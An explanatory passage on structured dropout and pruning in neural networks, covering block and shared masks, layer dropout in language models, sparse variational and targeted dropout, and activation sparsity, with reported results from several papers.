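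### What grouping does to the objective

Grouping changes the regularisation as well as the speed. In linear regression, standard dropout adds a penalty of $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$. If all the inputs in a group $G$ share one decision, they survive or disappear together, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_G\Big(\sum_{j\in G} w_j x_j\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose 128 units each contribute 0.01 to an output, and the dropout rate is 0.5. With separate masks, the penalty is 128 × 0.01² = 0.0128. With one shared mask, it is 1.28² ≈ 1.64, or 128 times as much, because the mask drops all 128 contributions together.

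Sharing a mask has the opposite effect on units that cancel each other, because it lowers their penalty. In the earlier example of the smudged 5s, unit A contributes 1 and unit B contributes −1, and separate masks give a penalty of 2. If A and B share a mask, their total is 0 whether they are kept or dropped, so the penalty is 0. A group mask therefore discourages co-adaptation only between groups, and units in the same group can still correct each other's mistakes.

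Sharing a mask across the examples in a batch does not change the average loss, because each example still gets every possible mask with the same probability as before. But it makes the updates noisier, because all the examples lose the same units at the same time.

### Masks that match the processor's tiles

Lo designed SparseDrop, a form of dropout that zeroes blocks of 128 by 128 activations. The blocks match the tiles that the GPU multiplies, so the program doesn't need to load a zeroed block or the weights that go with it. The backward pass can also skip these blocks when it computes the gradients.

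The tile shape that suits the forward pass may not suit the backward pass, and using one shape for both sometimes cut throughput by a factor of 2 to 10. Lo solved this by splitting each block of the mask into smaller pieces that all keep the block's value, so that each pass could use its own tile shape.

On an RTX 2060 Max-Q, a consumer GPU, SparseDrop multiplied 1,024 by 1,024 matrices faster than dense multiplication once more than about 5% of the activations were zero, and the time fell linearly as that percentage rose. The speedup depended on a custom mask generator, since drawing block masks with ordinary PyTorch code and then multiplying densely was much slower than standard dropout. In complete models, which include other computation, SparseDrop was faster than standard dropout once about 20% of the activations were zero.

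In the earlier timing comparison of four small models, Lo also trained each model with SparseDrop, using the same stopping rule and the best dropout rate for each method. The last row gives validation loss, and the others give accuracy.

| Model and data | Best rate, standard | Best rate, SparseDrop | Result, standard | Result, SparseDrop | Minutes, standard | Minutes, SparseDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
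| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.3 | 97.82% | 97.61% | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| Vision transformer, Fashion MNIST | 0.5 | 0.2 | 86.84% | 87.04% | 38.08 | 22.62 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 53.05% | 56.79% | 24.73 | 45.05 |
| Language model, Shakespeare | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.448 | 1.430 | 46.8 | 42.6 |

Faster multiplication did not always shorten training. On CIFAR-10, SparseDrop took almost twice as long as standard dropout, probably because the model kept improving for longer, but it reached a higher accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, it took 41% less time. Lo attributes most of the time savings to faster steps, but the Fashion MNIST run used a dropout rate of 0.2, which is about where complete models start to benefit from the faster multiplication. Stopping earlier therefore probably explains much of that run's time saving.

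Large blocks also make the number of dropped units vary more. A layer of 1,024 units has only eight blocks per example. At a dropout rate of 0.5, both methods keep 512 units on average, but the standard deviation is 181 units with blocks and 16 with standard dropout. With blocks, about one draw in 256 drops the whole layer for an example.

### Dropping units for a whole batch

A processor can leave a unit out of a matrix product if the unit is dropped for every example in the batch. This almost never happens with standard dropout, but a mask shared across the batch guarantees it. *Structured in Space, Randomized in Time* (Sarma, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used shared masks to train LSTMs, drawing a new mask at each time step. The program packs the remaining activations and weights into smaller dense matrices and multiplies them. In one of the paper's models, a batch of 20 examples with 650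 units normally requires the product of a 20 × 650 matrix and a 650 × 650 matrix. A dropout rate of 0.5 shrinks these to about 20 × 325 and 325 × 650, which halves the arithmetic.

An LSTM carries two sets of activations from step to step, the hidden state and the cell state. Sarma and colleagues masked only the hidden state, so the new masks did not erase the longer-term memory in the cell state.

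The first of the two versions tested kept dropout where the original model had it and only made the masks shared. The second added shared dropout on the connections between time steps. In the table, lower perplexity and higher BLEU are better, and speedups are in brackets.

| Model | Original | Shared masks only | Shared masks and added dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium LSTM, Penn Treebank, perplexity | 82.70 | 83.01 (1.17×) | 80.84 (1.45×) |
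| Large LSTM, Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.40 | 82.39 (1.27×) | 76.05 (1.64×) |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 28.13 | 27.54 (1.17×) | 28.46 (1.31×) |
| English–Vietnamese translation, BLEU | 25.26 | 26.08 (1.09×) | 26.20 (1.23×) |

The second version gave the best results, but it also had more dropout than the original, so it does not show that shared masks regularise as well as separate ones. The first version is the fairer test, and it did worse than the original in three of the four cases. Since sharing leaves the average loss unchanged, extra noise in the updates is the likely cause. The speedups were measured only on the matrix multiplications and exclude the time spent packing, so a complete training run would gain less.

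Copying the weights of the surviving units into new, smaller matrices can take more time than it saves. *Improving compute efficacy frontiers with SliceOut* (Notin, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier method that does this, called controlled dropout. On Fashion MNIST, at a dropout rate of 0.5, an epoch took 26% longer than with standard dropout.

Their own method, SliceOut, avoids the copying by keeping a run of neighbouring units, whose weights are already next to each other in memory. In the same test, SliceOut took 13% less time per epoch than standard dropout and used 27% less memory. The time saving is small, given that multiplying between two half-sized layers takes only a quarter of the arithmetic needed for full-sized ones.

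Slices drop units near the ends of a layer more often than those in the middle. In a layer of 10 units with a dropout rate of 0.4, a slice of six units can start in five places. The first and last units each appear in only one of the five slices, while the two in the middle appear in all of them. In general, at a rate $p$ below 0.5, a fraction $1-2p$ of the units is never dropped. One version of SliceOut corrects the averages by dividing each activation by that unit's probability of being kept.

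Notin and colleagues removed slices of channels (the outputs of individual filters) in Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a rate of 0.5, training time per epoch fell by 24% to 34% and peak memory by 20% to 25%. Accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points below that of standard dropout at its best rate. In EfficientNet-B3, which had no dropout in the affected layers, a rate of 0.3 cut training time by 12% and raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0%.

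Transformers gained less from SliceOut. A language model with a width of 2,048 trained 11% faster at a rate of 0.3 and reached a perplexity of 28.1, the same as without dropout. A narrower model trained 8% faster, but its perplexity rose from 31.7 to 33.7. SliceOut was off for the last 10% of training in both models. The savings were modest because the models spend much of their time looking up token vectors and scoring a large vocabulary, which SliceOut does not speed up.

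### Skipping layers

A residual connection lets a network skip a whole layer by passing the layer's input straight to the next one. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, did this in image networks that were hard to train because of their depth. For each batch, they skipped block $\ell$ of $L$ with probability $\ell/(2L)$, so the last block was skipped half the time and the first almost never. They skipped early blocks less often because they reasoned that all later layers rely on the simple features from the early ones.

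With stochastic depth, a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks used about 40 of them per training step on average. Training on CIFAR-10 took 15 hours 7 minutes instead of 20 hours 42 minutes, a saving of 27%, and the error fell from 6.41% to 5.25%. Standard dropout gave practically no improvement on the same kind of network with batch normalisation. On ImageNet, however, stochastic depth gave a slightly higher error after the same number of epochs, 23.38% compared with 23.06%.

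Fan, Grave and Joulin applied the idea to transformers and called it LayerDrop in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019). At a rate of 0.2, LayerDrop lowered the perplexity of a 16-layer model on WikiText-103 from 18.7 to 18.3. Dropping half the layers almost doubled training speed. Dropping individual attention heads gave worse results than dropping layers and saved no time, because a GPU computes the heads in parallel. Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to remove layers permanently after training.

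Layer dropout can also make training unstable. Zhang and He (2020) tried it on BERT in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, and training often diverged at higher learning rates. They moved layer normalisation to the input of each sub-layer, started without layer dropout, and gradually raised its rate. This cut the average time per training sample by 24%. They argued that skipping layers is most disruptive early in training, when the layers are still changing their inputs a lot.

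### Layer dropout in large language models

Those results came from models that saw their data many times. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) tested layer dropout on modern language models that train for a single epoch. The study included more than 2,400 training runs on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters.

Their rule makes a separate decision for each sequence at each layer. If $h_\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$ for one sequence and $f_\ell$ is what the layer adds to it, then at training step $t$

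$$h_{\ell+1} = \begin{cases} h_\ell & \text{with probability } p_{\ell,t} \\[4pt] h_\ell + \dfrac{f_\ell(h_\ell)}{1-p_{\ell,t}} & \text{with probability } 1-p_{\ell,t}. \end{cases}$$

The division is inverted scaling, applied to a layer's contribution instead of to single activations. It let Elhoushi and colleagues use almost the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size at most dropout rates. In the version they recommend, the rate rises with depth and falls over training:

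$$p_{\ell,t} = p_{\max}\cdot\frac{\ell}{L-1}\cdot\Big(1-\frac{t}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the layers run from 0 to $L-1$ and the steps from 0 to $T-1$. With $p_{\max}=0.4$, training skips the last layer for 40% of sequences at the start, 20% halfway through and none at the end. For the middle layer, these figures are 20%, 10% and none. The average rate is $p_{\max}/4$, so the layers do 10% less arithmetic.

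The table gives the validation loss for three model sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute saved | Dropout rate | 271M | 503M | 906M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No layer dropout | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| 5% | Constant | 2.311 | 2.124 | 1.963 |
| 5% | Rises with depth, falls over time | 2.304 | 2.110 | 1.951 |
| 10% | Constant | 2.331 | 2.141 | 1.977 |
| 10% | Rises with depth, falls over time | 2.312 | 2.116 | 1.955 |
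| 20% | Constant | 2.369 | 2.174 | 2.008 |
| 20% | Rises with depth, falls over time | 2.361 | 2.147 | 1.983 |
| 20% | Rises with depth, rises over time | 2.442 | 2.257 | 2.090 |

The recommended schedule was best at every model size and every level of savings. A rate that rose over training, as in the BERT experiments, did worst. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that early noise makes the model explore more widely and that removing the noise later lets it settle. They also compare the schedule to growing a model during training, since the average number of active layers increases.

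They write that the 503M and 906M models beat their dense baselines at 5% savings. Their percentages show this only for the 906M model, by 0.06%, which is too little to count as an improvement without repeated runs.

The compute saved by layer dropout should be weighed against the higher loss. Going from the 503M model to the 906M one takes three to four times as much compute and lowers the loss by 0.157. On that trend, saving 10% of the compute with a smaller model would raise the loss by roughly 0.013, and saving 20% would raise it by roughly 0.028. Layer dropout raised the 906M model's loss by 0.002 at 10% savings and 0.030 at 20%, so it was worthwhile at 10% and about break-even at 20%. It raised the 271M model's loss by 0.018 at 10% savings, which was probably not worth it.

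Larger models seemed to tolerate higher rates. With 15% savings, a 1.8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than its dense baseline (1.836 compared with 1.849), but it scored lower on nine of eleven other tests and tied on the other two. With 20% savings, a 3.9-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than its baseline (1.745 compared with 1.732), but it scored higher on seven of the eleven tests. The largest model, with 8.2 billion parameters, saved 25% and reached a loss of 1.663, but it had no dense baseline.

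Deciding separately for each sequence which layers to drop gave a lower loss than deciding once for the whole batch. This fits the results for LSTMs, where sharing masks across examples usually hurt performance. Skipping whole layers also did slightly better than skipping attention and feed-forward sub-layers separately. That comparison is less reliable, because it lists a loss of 2.367 for the 271M model with layer dropout at a rate of 0.1, while the table above lists 2.331 for what appears to be the same setting.

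All the pretraining runs used Cerebras's own CS-3 systems, and the savings are measured in arithmetic operations in the layers, not hours. The time saved on GPUs could be smaller, because a GPU still has to load a layer's weights if even one sequence in the batch uses them. Elhoushi and colleagues expect similar speedups from both kinds of mask when batches and sequences are long enough for arithmetic to be the bottleneck.

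### Skipped layers and faster decoding

Layer dropout also makes a trained model less sensitive to missing layers. The table gives results for the two largest models that had dense baselines. "Early exit" means stopping after three quarters of the layers and predicting the next token from the output at that point.

| | 1.8B, dense | 1.8B, layer dropout | 3.9B, dense | 3.9B, layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
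| Loss with all layers | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Loss with every other layer skipped | 4.260 | 2.282 | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Loss with early exit | 3.943 | 2.329 | 3.834 | 2.143 |
| Decoding speedup | 1.10× | 1.34× | 1.02× | 1.54× |

The dense models broke down when layers were missing, while those trained with layer dropout got worse more gradually. Even so, the 3.9B model with half its layers did slightly worse than the complete dense 503M model, which had a loss of 2.110. Skipping layers in a large model is therefore a poor substitute for training a small one.

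This robustness is more useful in self-speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster without changing the output. Some of the model's layers draft several tokens, and the complete model then checks them together. This saves time if drafting is fast and the complete model accepts most of the tokens. A model trained with layer dropout can skip more layers and still draft well. In the 504M model, a constant schedule with $p_{\max}=0.4$ cut the drafting time per token from 66% to 42% of the complete model's time, while the share of accepted tokens rose from 90% to 97%. Decoding was 1.43 times as fast as normal, compared with 1.03 times for the dense model.

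The decoding speedup remained even when dropout fell to zero by the end of training. For the 906M model, at 10% compute savings, this schedule gave a speedup of 1.29, compared with 1.32 for constant dropout. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) found that image networks trained with stochastic depth also tolerate skipped layers after deployment.

### How well coarse masks regularise

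Coarse masks should work better than scattered ones on images because neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer's output carry similar information, so dropping a single position hides very little. *DropBlock* (2018), by Ghiasi, Lin and Le, instead removes a whole region, which forces the network to rely on other parts of the image. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.51% to 78.13%.

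*Revisiting Structured Dropout* (Zhao, Dada and colleagues, 2022) compared scattered and block masks, with three runs of each. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 94.70% accuracy with standard dropout and 95.05% with DropBlock. On MNLI, RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, reached 87.51% with standard dropout and 87.71% with DropBlock. These gaps are about one or two standard deviations, so they suggest that blocks do at least as well, but not that they are clearly better. A coarser version that removed the same block from every channel scored 94.77% on CIFAR-10 and 87.39% on MNLI.

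The effect of the coarser version also depended on its schedule. At a constant rate, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.37% without dropout to 93.11%, but it beat the baseline when the rate rose during training. Zhao and colleagues explain that a regulariser is most useful once overfitting begins. That may be why their best schedule is the reverse of the one for single-epoch language models, which have little chance to overfit.

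Evidence on layer dropout as a regulariser comes from models trained on repeated data. Stochastic depth reduced error on CIFAR-10, and Jha and colleagues found that when data was heavily repeated, zeroing a token's entire feed-forward output worked about as well as standard dropout. The 2026 study offers little evidence here because its models were trained on each token only once and it did not compare against standard dropout.

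Researchers disagree about whether coarse masks are stronger or weaker than scattered ones at the same rate. Lo found that SparseDrop raised the training loss more than standard dropout did, and that its best rate was lower than standard dropout's on three of the four tasks. Notin and colleagues describe SliceOut as milder, because a layer has far fewer possible slices than scattered masks. SliceOut may also be milder because it never removes some of the units, but above a rate of 0.5 it can remove any of them. At 0.9, its accuracy on Fashion MNIST fell to 73%, compared with 86% for standard dropout. A rate tuned for scattered masks may therefore not suit coarse ones, and the search for a new rate should include lower values.

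## Getting a smaller model when random masks do not give one

To make a trained model smaller, an engineer has to delete part of it for good. This takes a pattern of deletions that meets three requirements:

- It is fixed, because a weight that even one input needs has to stay in storage.
- The engineer knows it before releasing the model.
- It removes parts that matter little, so that the smaller model still works well.

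A dropout mask meets none of the three requirements. It changes with every example, it no longer exists after training, and it selects units purely at random. At a rate of 0.5, ten examples will together use all but about one of a layer's 1,000 units, and 20 examples will almost certainly use them all. Freezing one mask at the end of training would meet the first two requirements but not the third.

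### The same layer with dropout and with pruning

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 output units has a million weights, excluding biases, and they take up 2 MB at 16 bits each. The table compares dropout at a rate of 0.5 with two ways of removing half of such a layer.

| | Weights stored | Weights, MB | Positions, MB | Total, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout | 1,000,000 | 2 | – | 2 |
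| Half the weights removed, bitmap of positions | 500,000 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Half the weights removed, 16-bit position for each | 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half the output units removed | 500,000 | 1 | – | 1 |

As with dropped activations, recording the positions in a bitmap saves 44%, and recording them as 16-bit numbers saves nothing. Higher pruning rates save more. With 90% of the weights pruned, the bitmap version takes 0.325 MB, about a sixth of the original size.

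Removing whole units needs no list of positions, and it shrinks the next layer too. If that layer also has a million weights, it loses the 500,000 that connected it to the deleted units. But units are harder to remove without losing accuracy, because each one takes useful weights with it.

### Sparse variational dropout

Some methods start from dropout and produce a fixed pattern. One replaces the zeros with continuous noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha = p/(1-p)$, the same mean and variance as the mask in standard dropout with inverted scaling. Srivastava and colleagues found that Gaussian dropout worked at least as well, with an error of 0.95% on MNIST compared with 1.08% for standard dropout.

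Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own noise level and let training choose it. In each step, the network uses

$$w_{ij} = \theta_{ij}\,(1 + \sqrt{\alpha_{ij}}\,\varepsilon_{ij}), \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the weight's average value. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty for each weight, which comes from a Bayesian argument and is approximately

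$$D(\alpha) \approx 0.636\,\big(1-\sigma(1.873 + 1.487\ln\alpha)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The penalty falls as the noise rises, from 2.94 at $\alpha = 0.01$ to 0.43 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.03 at $\alpha = 20$. Noise in a useful weight damages the predictions, so the loss keeps its $\alpha$ low. Nothing holds back the noise in a useless weight, so its $\alpha$ grows, and the weight itself shrinks towards zero to keep the noise out of the output. In a linear regression with one input, the best $\theta$ is the ordinary least-squares weight divided by $1+\alpha$.

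The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network normally until it converges.
2. Give each weight a noise level, and train the weights and noise levels together for another 10 to 30 epochs.
3. Delete every weight with $\ln\alpha > 3$, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 0.95.
4. Keep the other $\theta_{ij}$ as the final weights. They usually need no further training.

The method can start from random weights, but in larger networks it then deletes many of them before they have learned anything. Large noise also makes the gradients very erratic. Molchanov and colleagues solved this by treating the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\alpha_{ij}}\,|\theta_{ij}|$, as a separate parameter, so the noise no longer multiplies the gradient of $\theta_{ij}$.

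| Network and data | Original error | Error after deletion | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, fully connected, MNIST | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68× |
| LeNet-5, convolutional, MNIST | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280× |
| VGG-like, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48× |

An earlier pruning method had reduced the number of weights in the two MNIST networks 12-fold. These figures are for the number of weights, not bytes. If storing each remaining weight's position took as many bytes as the weight itself, the 68-fold reduction would fall to about 34-fold.

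Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels. Networks with standard dropout memorised the labels, but sparse variational dropout removed every weight, leaving a network that made the same prediction for every image. A constant prediction is correct when there is nothing to learn. However, a network that had already memorised the labels could keep them.

### Targeted dropout

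*Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (Gomez, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies dropout only to the weights that pruning would later remove. Magnitude pruning, the simplest common method, deletes the weights closest to zero. At each training step, targeted dropout selects the fraction $\gamma$ of each unit's incoming weights that are closest to zero and drops each of them with probability $p$. The network therefore learns to work without its small weights, and the engineer deletes them after training.

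For example, suppose a unit has incoming weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05), and $\gamma$ and $p$ are both 0.5. The candidates for dropping are −0.1 and 0.05, and each has a 50% chance of being kept. Because small weights are sometimes kept, a useful one can grow and leave the candidate list. The unit version works the same way but ranks units by the length of their incoming weight vectors.

The table gives the accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after magnitude pruning. "Matched" targeted dropout uses $\gamma = p = 0.5$, so it drops a quarter of the weights or units on average, the same as standard dropout at a rate of 0.25. The strong version uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.75$ for weights, and $\gamma = 0.75$ and $p = 0.9$ for units.

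| Accuracy (%) | No dropout | Standard dropout | Targeted, matched | Targeted, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights kept | 93.71 | 93.62 | 93.03 | 92.53 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 92.20 | 93.07 | 92.99 | 92.54 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 81.88 | 72.29 | 92.22 | 92.56 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 14.63 | 10.05 | 28.27 | 92.48 |
| All units kept | 93.69 | 92.43 | 92.21 | 89.78 |
| 10% of units pruned | 90.05 | 67.52 | 91.96 | 90.18 |
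| 50% of units pruned | 12.63 | 9.97 | 88.41 | 90.05 |
| 70% of units pruned | 11.70 | 10.01 | 17.41 | 90.03 |

The strong version lost almost no accuracy when pruning removed 90% of the weights. Accuracy did not drop much until the pruned share was well above $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ should be at least as large as the share an engineer plans to remove. Preparing for heavy unit pruning lowered accuracy even before pruning, when the strong version was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

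These networks did so badly without targeted dropout partly because nobody retrained them after pruning. A fairer control is to delete a random set of weights or units before training. Deleting random units gives a narrower network. Gomez and colleagues compared this control with a version of their method that gradually raises $\gamma$ and $p$.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Random deletion before training | Targeted dropout |
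|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights removed | 92.58 | 93.29 |
| 90% of weights removed | 90.66 | 92.51 |
| 99% of weights removed | 80.86 | 88.80 |
| 85% of units removed | 88.52 | 88.59 |
| 95% of units removed | 79.09 | 80.65 |

Choosing the right weights made little difference at 50% sparsity but a large one at 99%. Choosing which units to remove gained at most 1.6 points over a narrower network, except for a VGG network on CIFAR-100 with 75% of the units removed, where accuracy was 52.6% compared with 49.0%. The paper reports accuracies of 88.80% and 87.03% at 99% sparsity, which are 5 to 7 points below the ordinary network's 93.7%, although its introduction describes the loss as less than 4%.

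Networks trained on harder tasks could not be pruned as much. A translation transformer trained with targeted dropout still had a BLEU score of 24.1 after losing 70% of its weights, compared with 8.9 for an ordinary transformer. At 80%, the score of the targeted-dropout model fell to 12.4. On ImageNet, removing just 20% of the units from a large ResNet cut accuracy from 74.3% to 59.4%, even with targeted dropout.

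### Simple pruning at a larger scale

The 280-fold reduction came from a small network on an easy task. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compares sparse variational dropout with gradual magnitude pruning on two larger models, in more than 4,000 experiments. It does not test targeted dropout. The pruning method deletes the smallest weights on a schedule during training, but gradient updates can restore deleted weights.

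On English–German translation, variational dropout did better at low and moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning did better once 80% or more of the weights were removed. On ImageNet, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning. It kept a ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy with less than 4% of its weights, compared with 76.69% for the dense network.

Part of this advantage came from how the zeros were distributed across layers. Variational dropout had kept more weights in the first and last layers, whereas magnitude pruning had removed the same share from every layer. When Gale and colleagues left the first layer intact, pruned the last one less and trained for 1.5 times as many steps, magnitude pruning outperformed variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels. With 80% of the weights removed, its accuracy was 76.52%.

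Variational dropout also more than doubled the memory needed to train ResNet-50, and it used about three times as many processor-hours as magnitude pruning (9.75 hours on 32 processors, compared with 12.5 hours on eight). Gradual magnitude pruning is therefore the better first choice for most purposes, and variational dropout is mainly of interest at extreme sparsity.

The same study tested $\ell_0$ regularisation, which learns a probability of dropping each weight. Gale and colleagues could not get it to produce a sparse ResNet-50 without seriously reducing its accuracy. One difficulty was that a weight set to zero in 10% of training steps is not zero at test time. In a smaller network, the method produced zeros during training but none in the final weights, a problem it shares with standard dropout.

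### Whether ordinary dropout makes pruning easier

A network trained with dropout has been trained with parts missing, so it might tolerate pruning better. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what the pruning removes.

Dropout clearly helps a network tolerate the random removal of units after training. Pan and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and then removed 70% of the hidden units at random. With a training dropout rate below about 0.25, the damaged networks got worse as the training set grew. With rates between about 0.25 and 0.7, they improved with more data, as intact networks do. Above 0.7, the networks could not learn properly even before units were removed.

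Nobody would choose units at random in practice, and results for magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights or units, are mixed. In tests by Gomez and colleagues, standard dropout gave slightly higher accuracy than no dropout when pruning removed 40% to 60% of the weights, but lower accuracy from 70% onwards. When pruning removed whole units, dropout gave far lower accuracy even with only the smallest tenth gone. This is surprising, because the network had trained with a random quarter of its units missing. Part of the reason may be that dropout makes all hidden units equally important, as in the earlier result for linear networks, which would make size a poor guide to which units to remove.

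Frankle and Carbin (2018) found more encouraging results with retraining in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, and repeated the cycle. The table gives the accuracy gains, in percentage points, for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

| | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain from pruning, without dropout | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
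| Gain from dropout at 0.5, before pruning | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Best further gain from pruning, with dropout | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Dropout and pruning worked well together, and in two of the three networks pruning improved accuracy more with dropout than without it. Frankle and Carbin suggest that dropout may prepare a network for pruning. But higher accuracy does not make a network smaller. Gale and colleagues also could not reproduce the basic lottery-ticket result on their larger models.

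Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, proved that in wide two-layer ReLU networks, at least one of the masked networks that appear during training has a low test error on its own, so it could in principle replace the complete network. The proof assumes that the classes are separable by a margin, and for a margin of 0.1 it requires a width of more than 2.4 billion units.

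*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) reports that dropout tends to align the incoming weights of different units, which makes the network equivalent to a narrower one. For example, take two ReLU units without biases, with incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) and outgoing weights 3 and 1. The second unit's activation is always twice the first's, so a single unit with incoming weights (1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 5 can replace both. Magnitude pruning would miss this because neither unit has small weights, so an engineer would have to look for aligned units and merge them.

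Dropout may prepare a network for pruning, but it does not delete weights itself. In one of the small networks trained with dropout in *Net-Trim* (2016), 2,483 of the 2,500 weights in the middle layer were still active after training, and a separate pruning step reduced them to 467. Other regularisers can also prepare a network for pruning. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) found that stronger weight decay made magnitude pruning much more effective on CIFAR-10, although it usually lowered accuracy and made training take longer.

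Anyone who plans to prune should therefore choose the pruning method first, then train with and without dropout and compare the pruned networks at the same size. The comparison should also include a narrower network trained from scratch.

### Sparser activations after dropout

Srivastava and colleagues noticed that dropout also changes a network's activations after the masks are removed. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST. Each had 256 hidden ReLU units, and one used dropout at a rate of 0.5. On test images, the average activation was about 2.0 without dropout and 0.7 with it. With dropout, the distribution of activations also peaked sharply at zero, and very few units were highly active.

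The penalty from linear regression suggests a reason. Switching off two units whose contributions cancel lowers the penalty without changing the output, so dropout favours solutions in which units stay inactive unless they are needed.

The lower average activation is weak evidence of sparsity on its own, because rescaling a unit's weights can shrink its activation without changing what the network computes. The peak at zero is better evidence, because rescaling cannot create zeros. However, the result comes from small models, and sparser activations do not reduce a model's size.

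### Zeros that remain at inference

The zeros in a trained network come from ReLU and not from the dropout mask, so they also appear in networks trained without dropout.

Kurtz and colleagues measured them in image networks trained on ImageNet. On average, 53% of the activations were zero in ResNet-50 and 57% in the deeper ResNet-101. Doubling the width raised these figures to 58% and 63%. To get more zeros, they replaced ReLU with a version that also sets small positive values to zero, and retrained with a penalty on

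$$H(v) = \frac{\big(\sum_i |v_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

This value is 4 for the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) but 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0), and rescaling the activations does not change it. The extra zeros reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. However, each layer had a sharp limit beyond which retraining could not restore the accuracy. The extra sparsity contributed to the CPU speedups described earlier.

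*SAS* (Sekikawa and Yashima, 2024) makes activation zeros usable on GPUs by building activations with exactly one nonzero value in each group of, for example, two or four, so that sparse tensor cores can skip the zeros. But it uses this to run a wider layer with the same number of multiplications, so the stored model gets larger. The method improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7%.

### Activation sparsity in current language models

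Some language models now have far more zeros than these image networks. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of zeros in the feed-forward layers of two models with squared ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, it rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches. Cetin and colleagues' models were even sparser, and their number of active units varied considerably between layers and between tokens.

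Liu and colleagues note that recent open models do not report using dropout, so it is unlikely to have caused this sparsity. The zeros in these studies come from the activation function and from penalties chosen to produce them.

Many language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to create the zeros. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) creates them during training by setting small values to zero at the input of every weight matrix and adding a penalty that is larger where a zero would save more multiplications. It targets hardware that computes only when a signal is not zero. *ActTail* (2026) addresses how many activations to remove in each part of a model, because removing the same share everywhere can reduce accuracy unnecessarily at high sparsity.

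All these methods reduce the work per token but keep every weight in storage, because another token may use it. Reducing storage still requires deleting weights permanently, and some developers now do this during pretraining. *EfficientLLM* (2025) alternates pruning steps with ordinary training steps until the model reaches its target size. In its experiments, the slower the pruning, the better the model. The fastest schedule reached the target size after 2.5 billion tokens and the slowest after 72.1 billion.
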